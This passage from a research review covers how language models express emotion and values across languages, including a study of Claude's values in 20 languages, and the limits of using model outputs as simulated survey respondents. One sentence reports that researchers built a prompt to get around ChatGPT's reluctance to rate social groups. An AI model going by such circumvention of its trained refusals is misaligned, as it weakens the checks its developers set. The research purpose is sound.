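*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) provides some evidence that models with similar internal arrangements of emotions can behave differently. It compared how 12 small models arranged 21 emotions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 across five of the six model families. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.81, although they were at opposite extremes on tests of compliance. Those tests didn't measure emotional tone, so this evidence is indirect.

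Instruction tuning also changed the arrangement very little in those five families, with correlations of at least 0.92 between the base and tuned versions. If tuning makes models more cheerful, it may do so mainly by changing which emotions they express rather than how those emotions relate to one another, though Jeong didn't test this. He notes that Anthropic has found 171 emotion directions in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that researchers can manipulate them.

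Jeong's results also make it harder to apply these findings to a model's own tone. He usually located emotions in a model's activity by having it read passages, as Reichman and colleagues did. When he compared the arrangement of emotions found this way with the one found while the model was writing, the correlation was only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. Small changes to the writing procedure also altered the results drastically, so the low correlations may partly reflect unreliable measurement. Until researchers resolve this, a direction that tracks the anger in someone else's post is weak evidence about the anger in the model's reply.

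A more direct study would ask a model to write posts about mask mandates in several languages, without naming a group, and measure how active each emotion direction is as it writes. This could show whether the model suppresses anger more in one language than another. Researchers would still have to compare the posts with ones by people who speak each language to learn whose tone they resemble.

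## What a deployed assistant expresses in twenty languages

*Claude's values across models and languages* (Anthropic, July 2026) analyzes 309,815 conversations in the 20 languages most used on Claude.ai. Anthropic's researchers had Claude label the values expressed in its own replies, then compared the languages on four broad scales.

The labels are for values such as encouragement and accuracy rather than emotions, but one of the four scales runs from warmth to rigor, and warmth is a large part of a reply's emotional tone.

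### From 3,307 values to four axes

The list of values comes from an earlier study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). It took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. It defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence Claude's reply in these conversations. For example, if a user complains that their role at work doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping it, the reply expresses "personal agency". Claude identified 3,307 values this way, and human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8 percent of the time. The values depended heavily on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events.

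For the 2026 study, the researchers grouped these values by hand into 339 broader ones. They drew new conversations from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. They took an equal number of conversations, about 5,000, for each combination of the 20 languages and three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7), all with users who had given Claude a subjective task. Sonnet 4.6 then marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's replies and identified the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

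This turned each conversation into a row of 339 yes-or-no answers. To make the rows easier to compare, the researchers used dimensionality reduction, which replaces many measurements with a few that capture how the originals vary together. Claude's "warm" replies were often also "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". One axis can therefore summarize all five labels, with the first three moving a conversation toward one end and the last two toward the other. A small set of the 339 values largely determines where a conversation falls on each of the four axes.

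People who speak different languages may ask for different things, so the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the user's values. Controlling for a factor means estimating how much of a difference it explains and comparing only what is left. If Hindi speakers asked for comfort more often than Russian speakers, the extra warmth that such requests usually receive would not count as an effect of Hindi.

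The four axes capture about 15 percent of the variation that remains after these controls. If all 339 values varied equally and independently, any four of them would account for only about 1 percent. Languages could also differ within the roughly 85 percent that the axes don't capture. For example, Claude might appeal to family duty more often in one language than in another without a clear difference on any of the four axes.

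### How the languages differed

The table gives some of the values that contribute most to each end of an axis, with the languages that the researchers single out.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages toward the first end | Languages toward the second end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodation, adaptability | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic | English |
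| Warmth or rigor | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
| Candor or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses varied most across languages in warmth versus rigor and in candor versus execution. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude expressed warmth through polite language, humor, playfulness and praise for the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it showed rigor by challenging assumptions, correcting details and asking for evidence.

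All these positions are relative to the average conversation in the sample, so the results don't show that Claude is cold in English. Claude could be very encouraging in English and even more so in Hindi, and other studies have found that models' English writing is more positive than people's.

English and Arabic leaned in opposite directions on all four axes, but these are probably fewer than four separate differences. Accommodation and respect for preferences are among the main contributors to both deference and brevity, so if Claude went along with users more readily in Arabic, that alone would move its replies toward both. The ends of an axis are also not always opposites. The Decoder notes that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candor and execution.

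### How large the differences are

Rankings of languages don't show how far apart they are. The results for the three models, on the same axes, give some idea of what counts as a large difference. Anthropic reports them in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual conversations are spread. Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 toward deference, a gap of 0.38. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the models didn't differ.

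The researchers call the differences between models small compared with the variation between conversations. The differences between languages may be larger or smaller than those between models. But with about 15,500 conversations per language, the study could detect differences much too small for any one user to notice.

As an example of how the language differences could matter in practice, the researchers imagine two people asking for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian. The Hindi speaker might read first about the plan's strengths, while the Russian speaker might be asked to justify the sales forecast. Even if both replies mentioned the same weaknesses, the two people could come away with different impressions of how good the plan was. Neither would see the other's reply, so neither would have reason to suspect that the language had mattered.

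The researchers are somewhat reassured that their axes match what users and staff say about the models. Sonnet 4.6 has a reputation for warmth and Opus 4.7 for rigor. But the match is imperfect. On the warmth axis, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 toward warmth and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 toward rigor. Because the sample drew equally from the three models, their averages should roughly cancel out, which puts Opus 4.7 at only about 0.07 toward rigor, less than Opus 4.6. Yet the study describes Opus 4.7 as the most rigorous of the three. Many of these impressions also come from Anthropic, as The Decoder points out, so they are not an independent check.

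### Language, users or the labeler

The study compares different people's conversations, so a difference between languages could come from the users. It controls only for what the labels record. In the 2025 study, Claude recorded a user's values only if the user stated them explicitly, and it found none in 55 percent of conversations. If the newer labels are similarly conservative, they would miss much of a user's tone. Someone who opens with a greeting and a joke may get a warmer reply than someone who pastes in a plan and types "Feedback?", even if neither states a value. Huang and colleagues found that Claude often expresses the same positive values as the user, and it may match their tone in a similar way.

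The controls could also remove differences that users experience. If Hindi speakers explicitly value warmth more often and Claude responds in kind, they receive warmer replies, but the study would attribute this to the users rather than the language. The adjusted difference is the right measure of whether Claude treats similar requests differently, but it is less useful for measuring how warm the replies to Hindi speakers are.

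The people who write to Claude in a given language are also an unusual sample of that language's speakers. Many people in India write to chatbots in English, for example, and those who choose Hindi may differ from them in age, education or profession. Anthropic lists age, profession and region among the factors that may affect Claude's values and still need study.

Claude may also label replies in some languages differently. Hindi has a respectful word for "you", *aap*, which people ordinarily use with strangers. A labeler that treated this as a sign of warmth would find warmth in neutral Hindi replies. Models from other companies have made comparable mistakes, such as detecting anger in harmless tweets in African American English. Sonnet 4.6 also labeled replies from its own model family, including its own, and may be less likely to detect habits that they share.

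To check for such problems, the researchers reviewed labels manually and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The Decoder reports that they still could not rule out some bias. Translation is a sensible test because a conversation should keep the same labels when only its language changes. But translated replies may lack the idioms and courtesies that Claude uses when it writes directly in Hindi, which are the phrases most likely to mislead the labeler. A better test would have Hindi speakers label a sample of original Hindi replies, especially if people who speak both Hindi and English labeled replies in both.

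If the differences are real, their cause is unknown. Anthropic suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more training data. The type of text may matter too, since Claude could learn a more formal tone in a language where professional writing is overrepresented. Or Claude may have learned that people give feedback differently in different languages.

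The first explanation would be fairly easy to check with the existing sample. Opus 4.7 leaned toward caution, rigor, depth and candor, as Claude did in English. If training gave Opus 4.7 these tendencies and worked best in English, then the gap between English and both Arabic and Hindi should be larger in Opus 4.7 than in Sonnet 4.6. A gap of the same size in all three models would suggest an earlier or more general cause, such as the pretraining text.

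### Missing human replies

Real conversations avoid several weaknesses of laboratory tests. Users chose the subjects, so no researcher had to invent situations that might divide cultures. They wrote in their own words, without the translation errors that have affected many tests of emotion and moral judgment. Claude could also answer at length, so researchers can see whether it encourages someone or questions their assumptions, which they couldn't learn from a multiple-choice question about what a person would feel.

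But the study didn't compare Claude with human speakers of each language. It shows that Claude was warmer in Hindi than in Russian, but not whether Hindi speakers are warmer than Russian speakers when they give advice. Suppose researchers asked business advisers in Delhi and Moscow to comment on the same plan. If the Delhi advisers were much warmer, Claude would be adapting in the right direction, though perhaps not far enough. If the two groups were equally warm, Claude's extra warmth in Hindi would look more like a stereotype or a side effect of training.

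Choosing the right people for this comparison would be difficult. Social media posts are a poor match, because complaining about politics is quite different from giving feedback as an assistant. Even among advisers, a friend, a bank manager and a business professor would respond to the plan differently. A researcher would have to decide which of them Claude's role most resembles before judging whether its tone matched.

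*Values in the Wild* reports the values expressed by both Claude and its users in the same conversations. Five values, led by helpfulness and professionalism, made up nearly 24 percent of those Claude expressed. Users' values were more evenly spread, and the most common, authenticity, appeared in only 3.8 percent of conversations. The concentration of Claude's values resembles the narrowness that other studies have found in model-written text. But the difference is a poor measure of how Claude's values compare with those of people doing the same job, because Claude was answering requests while users were making them, and because the researchers counted implied values for Claude but only explicit ones for users.

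Pourdavood did have human data for Claude, from surveys in 90 countries, but he used prepared requests for advice. Nobody has yet combined real conversations with human answers to the same requests. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the study whose warmth Claude expresses in Hindi, let alone whether it should vary its warmth.

### Other companies' assistants

Evidence about other companies' assistants comes mainly from prompts that researchers wrote. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* (2026) tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its mini version) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) on translated prompts about sensitive topics. The models' value judgments still differed by language. Differences between users can't explain this, because the prompts were the same apart from translation. But the test covered opinions on particular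 topics, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 is also warmer in Hindi.

MIT Sloan (2025) describes research in which models given the same prompt in different languages differed in how much they emphasized independence or ties to other people, and in how analytic or holistic their reasoning was. These differences affected the advertising slogans the models wrote.

An article in the magazine The Argument emphasizes what stays the same across languages, and concludes that modern, secular and egalitarian values dominate chatbots' answers. The two findings are compatible, because an assistant could support equality between men and women in every language and still be more encouraging in Arabic than in English.

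Other companies' models may not show the same pattern as Claude. In another study, Anthropic tested models from several companies on generated dilemmas that made them choose between values. On the dilemmas that divided the models most, Claude models prioritized "ethical responsibility" and "intellectual integrity and objectivity" more than the others did. The study didn't compare languages, but if companies train their models toward different values, language may also affect those models differently.

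Outsiders have difficulty checking results from real conversations because the conversations are private. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The groups could ask questions about Claude conversations through the company's system without seeing the conversations. This lets outsiders choose the questions, but they still depend on the company's data and tools.

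Outside researchers could also use WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to compare ChatGPT's values across languages. Huang and colleagues include examples of their method applied to this collection. Researchers could have native speakers check the labels and write their own replies to some of the users' requests, then compare those replies with ChatGPT's.

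## Using model outputs in place of human respondents

Finding, paying and checking native speakers is slow and expensive, and surveying a whole country is more so. Some researchers and companies have therefore tried using a model's answers in place of people's, calling these outputs simulated respondents or silicon samples.

### How a simulated survey works

Suppose a researcher wants to know how angry a city's residents are about higher bus fares. She uses an existing survey of real residents to write a short profile of each person, with characteristics such as age, income and politics. She then asks a model to answer as each person and treats the answers as a sample of the city's opinion.

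Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the method using GPT-3. They wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in several American surveys, such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and had the model complete a sentence about how that person voted. The method estimates a population's answers as:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | profile) × P(profile)

The estimate for a country is a sum over profiles, in which the answers the model predicts for each profile are weighted by the share of people who have that profile in the survey. Because the shares come from the survey, the people who write online don't have to be a fair sample of the country. But if the model's predictions for a group are wrong, including the right number of profiles from that group won't correct them.

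Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, gave ChatGPT the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Study, including each person's age, race, income, party and interest in politics. ChatGPT then rated groups such as Muslims, Christians and conservatives on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers repeated this about 30 times per person and compared the ratings with the respondents' own.

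### The case for simulated respondents

In Argyle and colleagues' study, GPT-3's predicted votes for the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the votes people reported. GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it can't have memorized the 2020 results. In another test, GPT-3 and people each listed four words to describe a party's supporters. Readers thought a person had written 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's, which cost $29 to generate.

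However, the profiles included each person's party and ideology, which nearly determine how most Americans vote. For strong partisans, the correlation was at least 0.99. For independents who leaned toward neither party, it was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 in the three elections. Argyle and colleagues note that political scientists expect these independents to be especially hard to predict, but these are also the voters researchers would most need to survey.

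The best-known result on morality comes from Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* GPT-3.5 rated the morality of 464 scenarios, from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. The scenarios where they differed involved competing intuitions. For example, people rated coaches rooting for the opposing team as immoral, but GPT-3.5 didn't.

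A high correlation shows that the model puts acts in roughly the right order, which is fairly easy when they range from rescue to serious harm, but the ratings themselves can still be wrong. Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models, including the one Dillion and colleagues used, with 940 people who rated 60 situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models rated bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better.

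One model used only nine different scores and the other 16, while the human ratings had 57. This comparison is a little unfair, because averaging many people's ratings produces more distinct values.

The strongest support for simulated respondents comes from predicting the results of experiments. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate people's responses under each experimental condition, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between simulated and real effects.

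GPT-4 predicted the experiments' results about as accurately as pooled human forecasts did. The correlation between its predictions and the actual results remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so memory can't explain the result. But GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, by about a factor of two according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. Such a model can help a researcher choose between two messages, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much either would change people's minds.

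*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) found a similar exaggeration when it simulated 154 published experiments using GPT-4 in place of the human participants. Where the original studies had found no effect, GPT-4 produced a significant one 71.6 percent of the time. It reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another, as when a message angers one group but not another. Cultural differences in how people react to an event are interactions, so the 47 percent figure matters more for cultural research.

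A harder test is to predict what a particular person will say. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a study they updated in 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, completed surveys and took part in experiments. Claude then predicted their answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes.

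With only a demographic profile, Claude gave the person's own answer 60.4 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for giving everyone the most common answer. With the person's interview and answers to other survey questions, Claude reached 72.8 percent. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5 percent of their answers. Detailed information about a person therefore helps a great deal, but the short profiles that most simulated surveys use add very little, even with a strong model.

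### Answers that vary too little

A model can reproduce a population's average and still misrepresent the population. In an invented example, half of a city's residents ride the bus and half drive, and everyone rates their anger about higher bus fares from 0 to 10. Bus riders split evenly between 10 and 6, and drivers between 4 and 0, so the average is 5. Two models also average 5, but one gives only bland answers between 4 and 6, and the other gives stereotypes, answering 9 for every rider and 1 for every driver.

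| | Overall average | Riders' average | Drivers' average | Standard deviation | Share answering 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 5 | 8 | 2 | 3.6 | 25% |
| Bland model | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 0% |
| Stereotyping model | 5 | 9 | 1 | 4.0 | 50% |

Both models get the overall average exactly right. But a mayor who relied on the bland model would think that nobody was furious, and one who relied on the stereotyping model would think that half the city was. The stereotyping model also produces a realistic overall spread, but it shows no disagreement among riders or among drivers.

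Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, found that GPT-3.5's answers to a moral questionnaire varied far less than people's. They gave it the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) 1,000 times and compared its answers with those of people from 19 populations. Even with the settings that made its answers most variable, its variance was 43 to 121 times smaller than people's, depending on the moral foundation (a standard deviation about 7 to 11 times smaller). They acknowledge that repeating a question to one model is more like asking one person 1,000 times than asking 1,000 people.

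Profiles increase the variety of a model's answers, but usually not enough to match the variety among people. Bisbee and colleagues measured how much more warmly partisans felt toward their own party than toward the other. The standard deviation of this gap was 31.4 points among people and 16.1 among ChatGPT's simulated respondents. In Park, Zou and colleagues' study, Claude's answers had 70 percent of the human standard deviation with demographic profiles, and 87 percent with interviews and surveys. Newer models don't always do better, since the older GPT-4o lost little variety with demographic profiles.

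Too little variety in a model's answers can lead researchers to plan a study with too few people. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people a researcher would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in partisan hostility since 2012. They got 129 from the human data but 16 from ChatGPT's, because ChatGPT's answers varied less and exaggerated the rise. A study of 16 people would detect the real change only about 15 percent of the time.

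A model may accurately describe how people's answers vary and still give the same answer every time it simulates one person. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model answering as one simulated person at a time chose option A in all 200 attempts. When asked for the distribution, it correctly gave 70 percent for A and 30 percent for B. Researchers can therefore estimate a population's split better by asking for percentages. However, percentages for separate questions don't show how the answers are related, such as whether the people who are angry about bus fares also distrust the mayor.

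Letting the model answer in words may also help. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that collects free-text answers and converts them into ratings by comparing their meaning with reference statements. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method produced a realistic spread of answers and ranked the products by people's interest in buying them nearly as reliably as a repeated human survey would. It is unknown whether the method works for grief or moral outrage.

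Making the output more random is less useful. Questionnaire answers from Münker's political personas varied widely between repetitions but matched people's answers only weakly. Random variation can make a sample look more human without reflecting actual disagreement among people.

### The wrong connections between answers

Researchers often want to know how a feeling relates to a person's other characteristics, such as whether older people are more hostile to a group than younger people with the same politics. They estimate this with regression, which measures how strongly one characteristic is associated with an answer when the others stay the same. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the human and simulated thermometer ratings. The results differed significantly for 48 percent of the associations, and about a third of those pointed in the opposite direction. A researcher using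 the simulated ratings could have concluded that a group felt warmer toward Muslims than others did, when the human ratings showed that it felt colder.

The simulations gave too much weight to politics. The Democrats ChatGPT simulated rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and its simulated Republicans' ratings were often too extreme as well. These errors were typically 10 to 20 points on the 100-point scale.

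Claude Opus 5.5 made similar mistakes. The people it simulated held fewer combinations of views that don't fit their political side than real people do. The average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 in Claude's simulations from demographic profiles, and still 0.38 when the simulations used interviews and surveys.

Abdurahman and colleagues also found that the connections between moral foundations in GPT-3.5's answers differed substantially from those in people's answers. This is a more basic problem than a wrong average, because if loyalty and authority scores are correlated among people but not among simulated respondents, the questionnaire isn't measuring the same moral outlook in both.

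### An outsider's view of a group

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) suggest that models learn about many groups from what outsiders say about them. Writers rarely state their own race or disability when discussing something else, so text that mentions an identity is often about the group rather than by one of its members.

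The researchers compared answers from four models, including GPT-4, with those of 3,200 human participants, across 16 American identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. One question asked what it is like to have a particular identity in American society. They used six measures to judge whether each model's answers were closer to those of group members or outsiders, which gave 24 comparisons per identity.

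The models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to its members' own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. A blind person has little reason to mention this, though a sighted person might expect blindness to shape someone's view of immigration in this way.

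Misportrayal depended on the group and the task. On political questions, models answering as White people were closer to outsiders in only 15 of 48 comparisons. When models judged whether a message was toxic, personas made little difference, so the researchers found no clear sign of misportrayal.

All four models also gave less varied answers than people did. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of the five possible ratings across 100 answers. Models answering as non-binary people often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, while human participants mentioned that non-binary people use different pronouns and disagree about who counts as non-binary. Raising GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, to 1.4 made it produce nonsense, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

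Wang and colleagues had more success when they replaced a label such as "Black man" with a name such as "Darnell Pierre". This usually moved the models' answers for Black men and women closer to those of group members, probably because names often appear beside text that the named people wrote themselves. Using names helped less for White people, and a name can't indicate a disability.

ChatGPT may also exaggerate partisan hostility because it takes an outsider's view. People overestimate how polarized others are, and Bisbee and colleagues' main prompt began with "You are". Prompts beginning with "I am" reduced the exaggeration but made the individual ratings less accurate overall.

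Wang and colleagues tested models from 2023, but newer models still give generic answers when prompted with demographic profiles. Given such a profile, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the real person 61 percent of the time and with a simulation given no information about the person 75 percent of the time. Given the interview and surveys, it agreed with the person 73 percent of the time and with the simulation 64 percent of the time.

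### Wording, remembered surveys and model updates

Two researchers simulating the same population can get different results if their prompts differ. When Bisbee and colleagues removed party and ideology from the profiles they gave ChatGPT, its errors rose sharply for politically charged groups but hardly changed for most racial and religious ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that the order and labels of the answer options also affect what models choose. Question order affects people's answers too, but it may affect a model's answers differently.

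*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices researchers make when they simulate respondents: the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the amount of demographic detail and how the answer scales are presented. With three options for each, a researcher could produce 81 different datasets without questioning anyone. Someone who tried several and reported the one that fit their theory could easily mislead readers, even unintentionally.

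Forcing a model to choose can create an opinion it would not otherwise express. ChatGPT's training discourages it from rating social groups, so Bisbee and colleagues had to design a prompt that got around this and required a number for every group. The resulting ratings are useful for testing simulated surveys, but they don't show how ChatGPT would respond in an ordinary conversation. Human respondents, by contrast, can skip questions they dislike, and researchers can learn from how many do.

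Another risk is that a model may have already seen a survey's results, so it could do well by reproducing them but fail on new questions. Bisbee and colleagues consider their own test easy because it used a famous American survey from before the end of ChatGPT's training period. ChatGPT did significantly worse on other questions and datasets. Abdurahman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing MFQ-2, which was new at the time, and Ashokkumar and colleagues did so by separately checking experiments that were not yet public.

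Model updates can also change the results. Bisbee and colleagues ran one prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated ChatGPT between the last two runs. According to their fitted lines, a group that ChatGPT rated at 10 in April would get about 14 in June and 27 in July, while a group rated at 90 would get about 88 and then 87. The coldest ratings had become much warmer, although every run was meant to simulate people living in 2019. OpenAI kept the older version available only until September 2023, so nobody can now repeat the original test.

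### Problems specific to emotion and culture

Several populations can share a language, so if a researcher asks a model in Spanish how people feel about a strict father, the answers could reflect Spain, Mexico, Spanish speakers in the United States or some mixture. Naming a country helps. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a test on the European Social Survey in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from -0.03 to 0.52. But a correlation of 0.52 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between countries, and European attitudes are unusually well documented.

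Many people write little or nothing online. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 37 percent of the world's population has never used the internet, and note that some cultures rely more on speech than on writing. Dillion and colleagues think models cannot reproduce the judgments of, for example, the Hadza in Tanzania. A researcher could add any number of Hadza profiles to a simulated survey, but the model would have little to base the answers on except what visitors have written about them.

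Even among people who post often, the angriest or most distressed are more likely to post about certain subjects. Argyle and colleagues' method corrects for having too many young people in the training text, but not for young people who post about abortion feeling more strongly than those who don't, because both groups have the same profile. Later training also changes the tone, often making it more positive than people's.

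Demographic profiles also leave out much of what shapes a person's emotions, such as whether the person is anxious or easygoing. *Persona-E²* (2026) had people read the same events and report their emotional reactions, then grouped them by personality. In two of the groups, agreement among members was 58 and 61 percent, while agreement with people outside the group was 38 and 35 percent.

Finally, because of display rules, people may not feel the emotions they state. An interviewer who suspects that a woman is hiding her anger could ask again in private, watch her face or find out whether she later joined a protest. With a simulated respondent, a researcher can only check the stated emotion against more text from the model.

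There is some evidence that simulations reproduce what people say better than what they do. Park, Zou and colleagues had participants play games in which they could keep or share real money. Adding interviews and surveys to the profiles did not make Claude's predictions of their choices more accurate, and predicting the average choice for everyone was about as accurate. Claude also too often chose the option that earned the most money. A model might predict that someone will say they forgive a friend, but not whether they will answer the friend's calls.

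### Correcting a model with a small human sample

Researchers can reduce some of these errors by combining many model answers with a smaller number of human ones. In prediction-powered inference, they measure how far the model is from people in the human sample and use the difference to correct the model's average:

estimate = (1/N) Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ))

Here f(X) is the model's answer for someone with profile X, and Y is the person's own answer. The first sum runs over all N profiles, and the second over the n people in the human sample.

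For example, suppose the model simulates 10,000 residents of the city and gives them an average anger of 4.0. The researcher then surveys 200 residents chosen at random, who average 5.3. The model's answers for those 200 people average 4.2, which is 1.1 points too low. Adding 1.1 to 4.0 gives an estimate of 5.1. This is slightly below the human average of 5.3 because, judging by the model's answers, the survey happened to reach residents a little angrier than the city as a whole.

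If the 200 people are a random sample of the same population, the correction removes the model's average error, however large it is. A bad model can still make the estimate less precise. When N is very large, the estimate's variance is about Var(Y − f(X))/n, compared with Var(Y)/n for the human sample alone. The model therefore improves precision only if its errors vary less from person to person than people's answers do.

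A refined version multiplies the model's answers by whatever factor makes the estimate most precise. The estimate's variance is about (1 − r²)Var(Y)/n, where r is the correlation between the model's answers and people's. With a correlation of 0.3, combining the model's answers with those of 200 people gives an estimate as precise as surveying 220 people without the model. That number rises to 267 with a correlation of 0.5 and 556 with a correlation of 0.8.

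This correlation has to be measured across individuals who answer the same question. Dillion and colleagues' figure of 0.95 compares average ratings of different scenarios, so a researcher can't use it to estimate how much the method would save. The method saves nothing if the model gives every resident the same answer. Demographic profiles helped Claude Opus 5.5 very little in predicting individual Americans' answers, so a correction based on such profiles would probably save little in a survey like that one. Interviews would help more, but the researcher would need one for each simulated resident, and Park, Zou and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments.

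Prediction-powered inference is more promising when the researcher already has informative data on everyone being studied, such as 10,000 posts about the fares. A model can label the anger in all of the posts, and native speakers can label a random 200 to correct the model's average. The result would still describe the people who posted rather than the whole city.

The correction also applies only to the population that the human sample represents. If the model underestimates riders' anger and overestimates drivers', a correction for the whole city will leave both groups' estimates wrong. Each group needs its own human sample. This reduces the savings most for minorities and speakers of smaller languages, whom models often have the least information about.

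In experiments, researchers can combine a model's predictions with participants' answers. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) consider it unreliable to replace participants with model predictions. They work out when several methods of combining the two sources make estimates more precise, and provide software to help researchers divide a budget between people and predictions.

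Researchers can also train the model further on human answers. Park, Zou and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on interviews, surveys and answers to the questions they wanted to predict, then tested it on different participants. It gave the person's own answer 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 62.2 percent when they trained it using only demographic information. It also removed more of the distortions than Claude did. But this method requires hundreds of people to answer the questions the researcher is studying. The study was also entirely in English.

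Knowing how much human data the model would replace helps in deciding whether to use any of these methods. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes measuring this as an equivalent sample size, the amount of human data that an algorithm trained for the task would need to predict as well as the model. If that sample is small, such as 40 people, surveying that many people may be simpler.

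### What researchers can use model outputs for

Model outputs are most useful before a study begins. Researchers can use simulated respondents to find confusing questions, think of reactions they had overlooked or choose which of 20 messages to test on people. Ashokkumar and colleagues' results support this last use, at least for American survey experiments. Bickley reports that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. However, a sample size based on the simulation is likely to be much too small.

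Researchers can also use a model's answers as evidence about the model. The study by He and colleagues examined whose tone ChatGPT's tweets resembled, which did not require ChatGPT to represent Americans. It is also reasonable to use a model to label people's own words if speakers of the language or dialect check a sample of the labels.

Using a model to estimate how a population feels requires much stronger evidence. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers must show that the samples are valid for each procedure and application, because a model's general abilities don't establish this. For example, a model that predicts Americans' votes well may still be wrong about shame among Moroccans. Realistic-looking answers aren't enough either, a point the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes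 about experiments.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that moral psychology can't do without human subjects. They were responding to Dillion and colleagues, who themselves recommend letting model data change a researcher's expectations only slightly and doubt that models will ever fully replace participants.

Researchers are most tempted to simulate respondents where human data is scarce. For instance, a researcher who wants to know how Hausa speakers feel about an event from last week can't measure or correct the model's error without answers from Hausa speakers. She could use the model's answers to decide what to ask real speakers, but if she publishes those answers, she should describe them as a model's guesses.

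## Whether a model should mirror the feelings of the people it talks to

A researcher who uses a model in place of Hausa speakers needs its answers to match theirs. But a Hausa speaker who asks the same model for advice may not want that, since she already knows how her neighbors would react and may be asking a chatbot for that reason.

He and colleagues write that how closely a model should match any one group, and whether it should match all groups equally, depend heavily on the application. They do not treat high affective alignment as a goal. For example, when a model helps moderate an online discussion, they expect one aligned with liberals to flag the comment "Wearing a mask is a personal choice, not a public responsibility" and one aligned with conservatives to leave it alone. Either reaction could be accurate in a simulated survey of one side, but would favor one side over the other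 on a forum that both use.

An assistant used around the world could adapt to the emotional norms of each user's community, keep the same character in every language, or show the range of ways people respond and let the user choose.

### Fitting the user's community

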